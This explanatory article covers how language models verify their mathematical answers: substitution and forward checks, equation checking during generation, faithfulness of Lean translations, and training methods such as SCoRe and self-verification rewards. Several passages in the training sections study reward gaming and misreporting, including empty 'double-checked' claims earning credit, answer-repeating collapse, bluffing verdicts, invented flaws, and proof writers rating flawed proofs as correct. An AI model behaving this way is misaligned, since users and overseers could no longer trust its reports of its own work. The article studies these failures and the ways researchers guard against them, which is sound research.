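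Letting the models use Python for calculations raised GPT-3.5's score on MATH by only 0.4 points (two problems) and GPT-4o's by 1.2 (six problems). Most of ProgCo's benefit on these problems therefore came from writing a structured test that starts from the answer, and little from exact arithmetic. Python helped more with following instructions such as a word limit, where GPT-4o's score rose from 87.8% to 91.3%.

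### Checking in both directions

BiVerify, the system from Zou and colleagues, combines a backward (substitution) check with a forward check. For each check, the model writes a plan and can then use software for exact arithmetic, algebra, counting cases and testing constraints. The model reads the results and decides whether the answer passes, so it can still draw the wrong conclusion from a correct calculation.

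A scheduler, which is a set of fixed rules, starts with the backward check and chooses what happens after each result:

- If the current answer has passed both checks, the system accepts it and stops.
- If the answer has passed only one check, the system runs the other.
- If a check fails and the model proposes a new answer, the system discards all earlier passes and repeats the failed check on the new answer.
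- If a check fails but the model keeps its answer, the model rewrites the test and runs it again.

The third rule prevents the system from accepting an answer because an earlier answer passed a check. The fourth is for cases like the garden, where the answer may be right and the test wrong, and it depends on the model recognising which one is wrong. The system runs at most four checks per problem and then returns its latest answer, even if that answer hasn't passed both.

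Zou and colleagues tested BiVerify on 170 problems: 120 from recent mathematics competitions, including both AIME sets, and 50 olympiad-level problems from AMO Bench. They used four models, three of them with thinking both off and on, which gave seven settings and 1,190 answers to check. They also ran each check alone.

| Model and mode | Initial accuracy | Backward only | Forward only | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
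| DeepSeek V4 Flash, thinking off | 44.1% | 61.2% | 60.6% | 71.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, thinking on | 88.8% | 89.4% | 86.5% | 88.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, thinking off | 38.8% | 57.1% | 69.4% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, thinking off | 22.9% | 29.4% | 70.6% | 70.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, thinking on | 50.6% | 61.2% | 63.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, thinking off | 36.5% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, thinking on | 37.6% | 42.4% | 39.4% | 45.9% |
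| Mean | 45.6% | 54.4% | 61.4% | 65.7% |

Nearly all of the advantage of forward checks over backward ones in the bottom row comes from GPT-5.4 mini with thinking off. Across the other six settings, forward checks averaged 59.9% and backward checks 58.6%. The two also make different mistakes, which would explain why combining them usually works better than using either one alone.

Passing both checks didn't guarantee a right answer. Of the 421 answers that passed the backward check and then the forward check at the first attempt, about 80 were wrong. The share that were right, about 81%, was still much higher than the 45.6% for all initial answers, although part of the difference may be that stronger models' answers passed more often.

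### Thinking, checking and cost

Turning on thinking alone raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy from 44.1% to 88.8%, while adding BiVerify alone raised it to 71.2%. With thinking already on, adding BiVerify made no overall difference. The model had already solved every AIME problem, so it could improve only on AMO Bench. Its score there rose from 62% to 64%, but it got one AIME problem wrong.

GPT-5.4 mini shows a different pattern. Low-effort thinking raised its accuracy to 50.6%, and BiVerify added another 15.9 points, bringing it to 66.5%. Its best result, 70.6%, came with thinking off. That is odd if thinking makes a model better at checking. But Zou and colleagues ran each combination only once, so a difference of four points, or seven problems, may not mean much.

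The comparison with other methods is harder to judge, because Zou and colleagues gave each method the same number of rounds but not the same number of tokens or tool calls. With DeepSeek V4 Flash and thinking off, BiVerify used about 28 model calls and 534,000 tokens per problem, and took about 7 minutes. A version of ProgCo with Python used 1.08 million tokens and took 20 minutes. But the study's voting method sampled only three solutions. A fairer test would compare BiVerify with voting, or with longer thinking, that also used half a million tokens per problem.

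Extra computation could explain some of BiVerify's gains. A forward check that works through each claim with algebra software is close to solving the problem again with better tools. This may explain why GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy rose from 22.9% to 70.6% with forward checks alone.

### When these checks stop paying off

Checking and revising improves accuracy only if initial accuracy is below c/(c + d), where c is the share of wrong answers corrected and d is the share of right answers made wrong. BiVerify corrected 261 of 647 wrong answers (40.3%) and made 22 of 543 right answers wrong (4.1%), so it breaks even at an initial accuracy of 40.3/(40.3 + 4.1), or about 91%. In the same tests, ProgCo's rates were 9.4% and 3.7%, so it breaks even at about 72%.

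The two systems spoiled almost the same share of right answers, so BiVerify's advantage comes from correcting more wrong ones. The backward check alone corrected 18.4% of wrong answers and spoiled 2.8% of right ones, so its gains and losses would cancel out at a starting accuracy of about 87%. The results for DeepSeek V4 Flash with thinking on, which started at 88.8%, fit these figures fairly well. ProgCo lowered its accuracy by 1.2 points, and BiVerify left it unchanged.

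These rates are averages over seven settings, though, and they predict the results for a single model poorly. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with thinking off, they predict a gain of about 24 points from BiVerify, but the actual gain was only 4.7. For GPT-5.4 mini with thinking off, they predict about 30 points, and the actual gain was 47.7. Anyone deciding whether to use such a system would need to measure both rates on their own model and problems.

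### Catching errors as the model writes

BiVerify starts checking only after the model has finished a solution, when an early mistake may already have spoiled everything after it. Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, check equations while the model is still writing. Their software looks for completed equations in the text and splits a chain such as a = b = c into a = b and b = c. It skips definitions and equations the model is trying to solve, such as x² + 2x + 1 = 0, because these aren't meant to hold for every x.

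An algebra program then calculates both sides. If an equation contains variables, the program substitutes several sets of numbers and compares the results. A check takes about 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and the model keeps writing while it runs. If the two sides differ, the software deletes whatever the model wrote after the faulty step. It then adds a sentence beginning "Wait, the line above is not correct", gives the two conflicting values, and lets the model continue.

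Tsui also added "Wait" after errors, but knew about those errors in advance, whereas this software has to find them.

Elimelech and colleagues tested three open-weight models on 2,700 symbolic mathematics problems, with five attempts at each. Accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.0% for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, from 45.2% to 48.2% for Gemma 4 12B, and from 23.4% to 24.8% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The replies were only 6–7% longer.

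Depending on the model, 22–72% of the wrong answers given without the checks contained a violation the software could detect. When the models retried those problems with the checks on, they got 21–51% of them right. That overstates the effect of the checks, because a second attempt sometimes succeeds by luck. The total number of wrong answers fell by only 1.8–14.9%. Among answers that triggered the detector, accuracy was 6 to 10 percentage points higher with the intervention than without it, which is a better estimate of the effect. Accuracy on the other answers didn't change measurably.

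The detector also flagged many correct answers. With no intervention, it would have flagged more than half of the larger Qwen model's answers, although only 37.6% were wrong. Even if 72% of those wrong answers contained a violation, about half of the flagged answers must have been correct. In some of these, the model may have made a slip and recovered without help. Others may be false alarms, since the software tests each equation without its context. For example, √(4x²) = 2x is true if the problem states that x is positive, but fails when the software tries a negative number.

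The method can't detect a misreading of the problem either, because the equations derived from a misreading can all be true. An identity check therefore can't replace substitution into the original problem, but it can catch an algebra mistake long before there is an answer to substitute.

### Does the test match the problem?

Proof assistants such as Lean perform the strictest software checks. A person or a model writes a statement and its proof in Lean's formal language, and Lean checks that every step follows. This is a forward check that doesn't rely on a language model's judgement.

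On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large release of results from an internal model, many with Lean code. According to Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), three of the papers without Lean code have since been withdrawn because of a sign error, the kind of mistake Lean catches.

However, Lean confirms only the statement in the code. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. Someone who sees the code pass could easily think Lean has checked the main result.

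A statement can also be subtly wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. In Lean, the usual symbol for the natural numbers includes zero, which makes a = b = c = 0 a solution and a direct translation false. This is fairly harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement and the failure may lead someone to notice the mistake.

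A translation that makes the statement too easy is more dangerous. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of a theorem that certain functions reach a maximum, meaning that at some point the function is at least as large as everywhere else. If the translator reverses the order of the conditions, the statement says only that for every point there is some point where the function is at least as large. This is trivially true because the two points can be the same, and Lean would accept a proof of it.

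Software can also confirm a wrong answer to a school problem if the translation into Lean drops a condition. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which some children share 12 candies and get 4 each, so there are 3 children. The translation kept the condition that the number of children divides 12 but dropped the condition that each child gets 4 candies. Lean could then confirm 6 as well as 3.

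Lin and colleagues use this to find bad translations. If a problem has only one answer and Lean accepts proofs of two different answers, the translation must be wrong. This test caught 5.4% of the statements written by three open-weight translation models. Lean had accepted an answer for only 46% of the statements, so at least 12% of those with an accepted answer were faulty. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the statements, a lighter version of the test flagged 1.8% of the problems.

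These figures are minimums because the test misses any mistranslated check that accepts only one wrong answer. The garden check with the sides mixed up is an example, since 8 is the only positive number it accepts.

Models are also more likely to mistranslate a wrong step than a right one. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean. Experts judged that it had changed the meaning of 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, the student had made a small slip, such as multiplying matrices whose sizes don't match. Lean couldn't process the faulty step, so the system kept adjusting the translation until Lean could process it, which corrected the student's mistake instead of exposing it.

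Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) call this silent correction in *FaithformBench*. They made thousands of reasoning steps false and looked for any that became provable after translation. One altered step involved a number x with 3ˣ = 5. A translation model declared x to be a whole number, but no whole number satisfies that equation. In logic, anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false conclusion became provable.

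All four models trained specifically for translation often made silent corrections, and those that were better at translating correct steps made them more often. General-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, made significantly fewer. A translator that performs well on correct solutions may therefore be a poor choice for finding errors, so it needs to be tested on wrong answers too.

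## Can training make a model check its answers well?

A program can run a test exactly, but the model still has to write the test and act on the result. Developers can try to train the model to do both. The usual training for reasoning models rewards only the final answer, so it teaches checking indirectly at best. Researchers have tried to teach it more directly by training models on examples of mistakes followed by corrections, rewarding a better second attempt, and rewarding a correct verdict on the model's own answer.

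### What a reward for the final answer teaches

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several responses to the same question, and a program rewards each one with, say, 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then makes the text of the better responses more likely and the text of the worse ones less likely. A common method called GRPO sets the size and direction of the change with

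A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the response's reward, m is the average reward for the group of responses, and s is the standard deviation of those rewards, a measure of how much they vary. If 12 of 16 responses to the bat-and-ball puzzle are right, m is 0.75 and s is 0.43. Each right response then gets a value of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73.

Every token in a response gets the same credit or blame, as *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains. This has odd effects on checks:

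- If a model reaches 0.10, substitutes it, gets a total of 1.20 and goes on to find 0.05, the check earns credit, as it should.
- If a model finds 0.05 at once and adds "I have double-checked this" without checking anything, that sentence earns the same credit.
- If a model reaches 0.10, correctly rejects it by substitution, and then slips in the algebra and answers 0.15, training makes its sound check less likely.

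Over many thousands of responses, some of these accidents cancel out. Checks that work appear more often in right responses, so training favours them a little. This effect depends on how much checking raises accuracy, so it weakens as the model's first answers improve. If a model's checks correct 40% of its wrong answers and spoil 1% of its right ones, they add 19.5 percentage points to its accuracy when half of its first answers are right, but only about 1 point when 95% are. If every response in a group is right, A is zero for all of them and the model learns nothing from that question.

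In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition problems, rewarding it only for single attempts. The model got 61.8% right at the first attempt, but its accuracy fell to 59.4% when they asked it to review its answers.

### The dispute over DeepSeek-R1

The best-known evidence that checking can emerge from such rewards comes from DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company trained DeepSeek-V3-Base by reinforcement learning alone, rewarding only right answers and a required format. Training raised the AIME 2024 score of the resulting model, R1-Zero, from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its use of ten reflective words, including "wait", "verify" and "check", rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was almost absent early in training and spiked after step 8,000 of 10,400.

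In one trace, R1-Zero was solving √(a − √(a + x)) = x when it wrote "That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back to the original equation. Substitution would have been useful because squaring both sides can introduce extraneous solutions. But in the published part of the trace, the model squares both sides again to re-solve the equation.

These counts have the same weaknesses as Tsui's, since the list includes common words such as "but", and the responses grew longer during training. DeepSeek also doubled the limit on response length at step 8,200, around when the use of "wait" spiked. The responses may also have grown because of the training algorithm, GRPO. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that GRPO divides the credit or penalty for a response by its length, so each token gets a smaller penalty in a long wrong answer than in a short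 one. This can make wrong answers longer whether or not the extra text is useful.

Liu and colleagues also gave 500 competition problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero was trained from. It already wrote "wait" and "Aha!", and in one response it suggested verifying the conditions of the problem again. R1-Zero reflected more often, but its reflective responses weren't necessarily more accurate. Reflection could still help, since a model may reflect more on problems that are harder for it. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) likewise found some self-reflection in a small Qwen2.5 base model, though much less than in a model trained on R1's output.

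*SRPO* (2025) supports DeepSeek's view. In the training run it describes, reflection and backtracking became more frequent, and the model began to substitute numbers and verify cases one by one. The paper is one of the few to mention substitution, but its evidence for this is selected examples, and it counts only phrases such as "recheck" and "wait".

*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough test so far, tracks the word "wait" through the training of many open models. In 18 reinforcement learning runs that started from base models which hardly ever wrote "wait", accuracy on MATH500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, yet in 17 of them the word stayed below 0.05 uses per thousand tokens. One 32-billion-parameter model went from 10.8% to 91.4% and used "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens.

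The word "wait" usually came from training data. In OLMo-3, an open model whose developers published every stage of its training, the word was almost absent after the first stage. It rose to about four uses per thousand tokens after a stage whose data included reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate from 4.9 to 12.4.

Reinforcement learning can also remove the word "Wait". Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 512 correct traces containing sentences that began with "Wait", and the model started writing such sentences too. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, it didn't write the word once in three million tokens, and its accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. Since all the example traces were correct, "Wait" may have served little purpose in them.

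This evidence supports the view that training strengthens a model's existing tendency to check its work rather than creating a new one. It also fits Gandhi and colleagues' finding that early examples determine what a model later learns from rewards. But a model can check its work without writing "wait", so changes in how often it uses the word don't necessarily match changes in how often it checks.

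Kou and colleagues also tested whether OLMo-3 wrote "wait" in response to errors, by giving it partial solutions with and without an inserted arithmetic error. Before reinforcement learning, the model wrote "wait" soon after 47.1% of the errors and 19.9% of the correct passages. Afterwards, the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%. Reinforcement learning therefore improved the model's existing ability to tell errors from correct steps, though it also led to more false alarms.

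The original question matters less for newer models. All four Qwen3.5 base models that Kou and colleagues tested already write "wait" before any such training, so researchers can't use them to observe training produce the habit from scratch.

### Mistakes followed by corrections

Before reasoning traces were widely available, Ye, Xu and colleagues (*Physics of Language Models*, 2024) tested whether a model could learn from solutions that contain mistakes. They used made-up school problems in which each quantity depends on others. A problem might give the number of backpacks in one room and define the numbers in other rooms in terms of it. The typical mistake is to start calculating a quantity before its inputs are known.

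A program inserted such mistakes into the training text at random. Each mistake named a quantity that the solver couldn't yet compute, and was immediately followed by a marker meaning "go back" and then a correct step. In the most extreme version, the program inserted a mistake with 50% probability at the start of each step. Ye and colleagues trained models from scratch on this text and compared them with models trained on the same number of tokens of error-free text.

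The training problems took at most 15 operations to solve. On test problems that took 23, accuracy rose from 78% after training on error-free text to about 94% after training on the text with the most errors. The models trained on mistakes had seen fewer problems, because solutions with mistakes were longer.

Models trained on mistakes can still make few of them. When the program inserted mistakes at a rate of 20%, the trained models went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. Even at a rate of 50%, the mistakes are spread over many possible wrong quantities, so a correct quantity can still be the most likely next choice.

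Ye and colleagues also studied error detection separately from error correction. They trained a small classifier on the activations of a model that had seen only error-free solutions. The classifier was 99% accurate at determining whether a quantity was ready to compute, but it detected only about 60% of the model's actual mistakes. When the researchers used it to make the model retry, accuracy on the hard problems rose only from 78% to 80%. Light fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of added parameters, didn't produce the improvement either when done on the text with corrections. Full fine-tuning did, but it took about as much data as the original training.

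These were artificial problems with one kind of mistake, and a clear marker followed each mistake. The models learned to check whether a step was possible, not whether a final answer met the original conditions. The researchers advised including corrections early in training, and several developers have since added reasoning traces, which naturally contain false starts, at that stage. Tsui's experiment with 5,306 traces showed that fine-tuning can also work, but Kang and colleagues saw no consistent benefit from raising the share of corrective traces.

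### Rewards for a better second attempt

Kumar and colleagues' method, SCoRe, rewards a model for improving its own answer. The model answers a problem, reads a message that there might be an error, and answers again. The message doesn't reveal whether the first answer was right.

The researchers first tried fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on examples of its own corrections. The table shows the results on MATH500, and its last two columns are shares of all problems.

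| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Its successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus right answers left alone | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus right answers left alone | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
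| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

A model fine-tuned only on successful corrections learned to change answers too readily. Adding examples of right answers left alone reduced this problem, but in one case the model stopped correcting anything. The examples also contained the original model's mistakes, and the model began to make different ones as it trained. It therefore got worse at correcting the mistakes it now made, even as it improved at correcting the old ones.

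Reinforcement learning solves the second problem, because the model practises on its current mistakes. But when Kumar and colleagues simply rewarded a right second answer, the model soon learned to give the best first answer it could and then repeat it, which they call collapse. On the training problems, this strategy gets as much reward as real correction, and it is presumably easier to learn.

SCoRe avoids the collapse in two stages. In the first, the model earns a reward only for its second answer, while a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. It therefore can't succeed just by improving the first answer. In the second stage, both answers earn rewards, and the second also earns a bonus:

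bonus = α × (r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive number, ideally above 1. With α = 2, the bonus is 2 if the model corrects a wrong answer, −2 if it makes a right one wrong, and 0 if correctness doesn't change.

With the bonus set at α = 2, two right answers earn 2 points in total, but a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 3. If training credited the first answer with that total, the model could learn to make mistakes on purpose and then correct them. The results show no sign of this, since first-attempt accuracy rose from 52.6% to 60.0%.

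SCoRe was the first method to bring a clear gain from self-correction without outside feedback, but on mathematics the model mostly learned to leave correct answers alone. Before training, its second attempt lowered accuracy by 11.2 points; after training, it raised accuracy by 4.4 points. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from spoiling fewer correct answers and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong ones. On programming problems, where Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro, most of the improvement came from fixing more wrong programs. The model fixed a wrong program on 15.2% of all problems, up from 7.9%, and spoiled a correct one on 3.0%, down from 4.9%.

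Four months later, DeepSeek-R1 made the separate second attempt less important, because a reasoning model can try again within a single trace. But the collapse still shows that rewarding the last answer won't necessarily teach a model to correct mistakes if it can earn the same reward by getting the answer right on the first try.

### Rewards for a correct verdict

A more direct approach is to reward the model for correctly judging whether its answer is right. *Trust, But Verify* (2025) combined this with the usual reward for solving problems, and other researchers did the same. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained some models only to judge answers.

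The researchers used Qwen2.5 chat models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. In each round, the model wrote eight answers to each of a batch of mathematics problems, and a program marked them right or wrong. The researchers discarded malformed and overlong answers, along with problems for which every answer was wrong. They then chose a varied set from the remaining answers, with equal numbers of right and wrong ones. The model judged whether each answer in this set was correct, and it was rewarded only when its verdict matched the program's, not for solving problems.

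Equal numbers of right and wrong answers matter because a model might otherwise learn to give the same verdict every time. If 90% of the answers were right, always saying "correct" would earn 90% of the possible reward, compared with 50% in a balanced set.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues trained the same models in the usual way, rewarding only right answers. Both kinds of training lasted 1,000 steps. The researchers then had the models judge solutions from a separate 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

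| Accuracy of verdicts | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to check |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion parameters | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training to solve problems barely affected the smallest model's verdicts and made the middle one's worse. But the largest model gained almost as much from learning to solve as from learning to check, so the claim that solving doesn't teach checking holds only for the two smaller models in this test. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) found that as models got better at solving problems through reinforcement learning, they also got better at judging final answers, but their judgements of whole chains of reasoning could get worse.

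More surprisingly, the models trained to check answers solved problems well. The next table shows their accuracy, averaged over 16 attempts at each problem.

| Benchmark | 1.5B, solve | 1.5B, check | 3B, solve | 3B, check | 7B, solve | 7B, check |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AMC 2023 | 30.5% | 33.0% | 50.9% | 46.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Minerva | 12.4% | 14.0% | 17.0% | 17.1% | 25.3% | 25.2% |
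| OlympiadBench | 20.6% | 22.2% | 27.4% | 32.1% | 37.8% | 39.8% |
| MATH500 | 53.7% | 54.6% | 59.6% | 65.6% | 70.9% | 74.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 2.9% | 4.8% | 8.1% | 9.2% | 16.3% | 19.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.8% | 1.3% | 8.1% | 6.3% | 18.1% | 11.7% |
| Average | 20.2% | 21.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% |

The averages are close, but the two larger models did better on AMC 2023 and AIME 2025 when trained to solve problems. The biggest gap, 6.4 points on AIME 2025, is about two problems out of 30.

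The models trained to check also wrote much less:

| Average tokens per response | Trained to solve | Trained to check |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3 billion parameters | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7 billion parameters | 4,458 | 1,152 |

On AIME 2024, the largest model used 1,575 tokens instead of 7,053 and was slightly more accurate. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model that judges well checks only when an error seems likely, avoiding empty checks. Another possible explanation is that training to solve made the responses longer, while training to check gave no incentive for longer ones.

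"Comparable to ordinary training" may also be a modest standard here, because neither kind of training improved the smallest model's score very much. With majority voting, that model scored 52.2% on MATH500 before either kind of training, 54.2% after learning to solve and 55.2% after learning to check.

Two further tests suggest that the models had learned something useful about errors. In one, GPT-4.1 inserted mistakes into the opening steps of solutions to 1,545 problems. A model trained to check answers recovered from these mistakes much more often than one trained to solve problems, which did barely better than the untrained model. The other test added the smallest model's verdicts to the vote on MATH500 answers. This raised accuracy from 55.2% to 56.4% when the model had learned to check, but lowered it from 54.2% to 53.0% when it had learned only to solve.

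Alternating between the two kinds of training worked best for the smallest and largest models, with averages of 22.7% and 40.3%. The middle model scored 29.4% with alternation, about the same as with training only to check. Alternating also worked better than rewarding both tasks in the same step. But the models are small by current standards, the tests were all in mathematics, and the extra training phase requires more computing. Later work such as *FABSVer* (2026) continues to train solving and checking together, partly because models trained only on final answers are often overconfident.

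### How an empty check can earn a reward

Rewarding a model for correct verdicts doesn't guarantee that it really checks the answers either. It could give the right verdict for a bad reason, and a program that grades only the verdict would still give it the full reward. For the bat-and-ball answer 0.10, "Wrong, because a ball can't cost less than a bat" would get the same reward as a proper substitution.

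The incentives are worse if only one of the two verdicts needs evidence. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies a reward for claiming that a statement follows or that code is correct, whether or not the claim is true. The model doesn't have to support the claim with a certificate, meaning evidence that a program can verify. A model can therefore get the reward by bluffing, but models that were better at producing certificates bluffed less.

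A model can use even genuine substitution checks to earn a reward without solving the problem as intended. It can guess values, substitute them one by one, and keep the first that works. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that rewards based on the final answer encourage this, since guessing and checking always beats giving up and earns as much as a derivation. This conjecture still needs testing in a controlled training experiment.

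### Rewards for honest self-assessment

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model, called a verifier, to check proofs, but its reward did not depend on whether its criticisms were real. Mathematicians scored proofs as 1 for complete, 0.5 for minor errors and 0 for fatal ones. The verifier had to list any flaws and predict the score. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the mathematicians'. It could therefore earn full reward on a flawed proof by predicting the right score, even if it had invented the flaw it listed.

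To prevent this, the researchers trained a second checker, called a meta-verifier, to judge whether the flaws the verifier reported existed and justified its score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by this judgement, so an invented flaw could reduce that reward to zero. The meta-verifier's average rating of the quality of the verifier's criticism rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed just as accurate.

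A separate problem appeared in the model that wrote the proofs. When it had to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to claim that the proof was correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. The researchers therefore gave it a reward for both parts:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The self-assessment scores well only if it predicts the verifier's score and describes the proof's flaws accurately. A sound proof with an accurate assessment scores 0.76 + 0.24 = 1. A fatally flawed proof scores 0.24 if the assessment identifies and explains the flaws, and 0 if it rates the proof as perfect. The model is therefore rewarded for reporting a flaw, but rewarded far more for fixing it, so it has no incentive to write bad proofs just to report their flaws.

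Using a lot of computing power, the trained model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. For each problem, it began with 64 proofs and checked each 64 times, then revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians graded the final proofs. The scores reflect the whole system, so they don't show how much the reward for honest self-assessment contributed.

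The method, which uses only forward checking, still relies on the verifier, because a flawed proof earns the full reward if the verifier accepts it. Shao and colleagues reduced this risk by running many checks on each new proof and retraining the verifier on the difficult cases.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes Aletheia, which uses Google's Gemini Deep Think to generate, verify and revise proofs in turn, and has extended this approach beyond competition problems to research-level mathematics. Another system, Nomos, which achieved top results on the 2025 Putnam problems, generated many proofs in parallel, scored them and combined the results. It used its judgements to choose between proofs, not to revise them in response to feedback.
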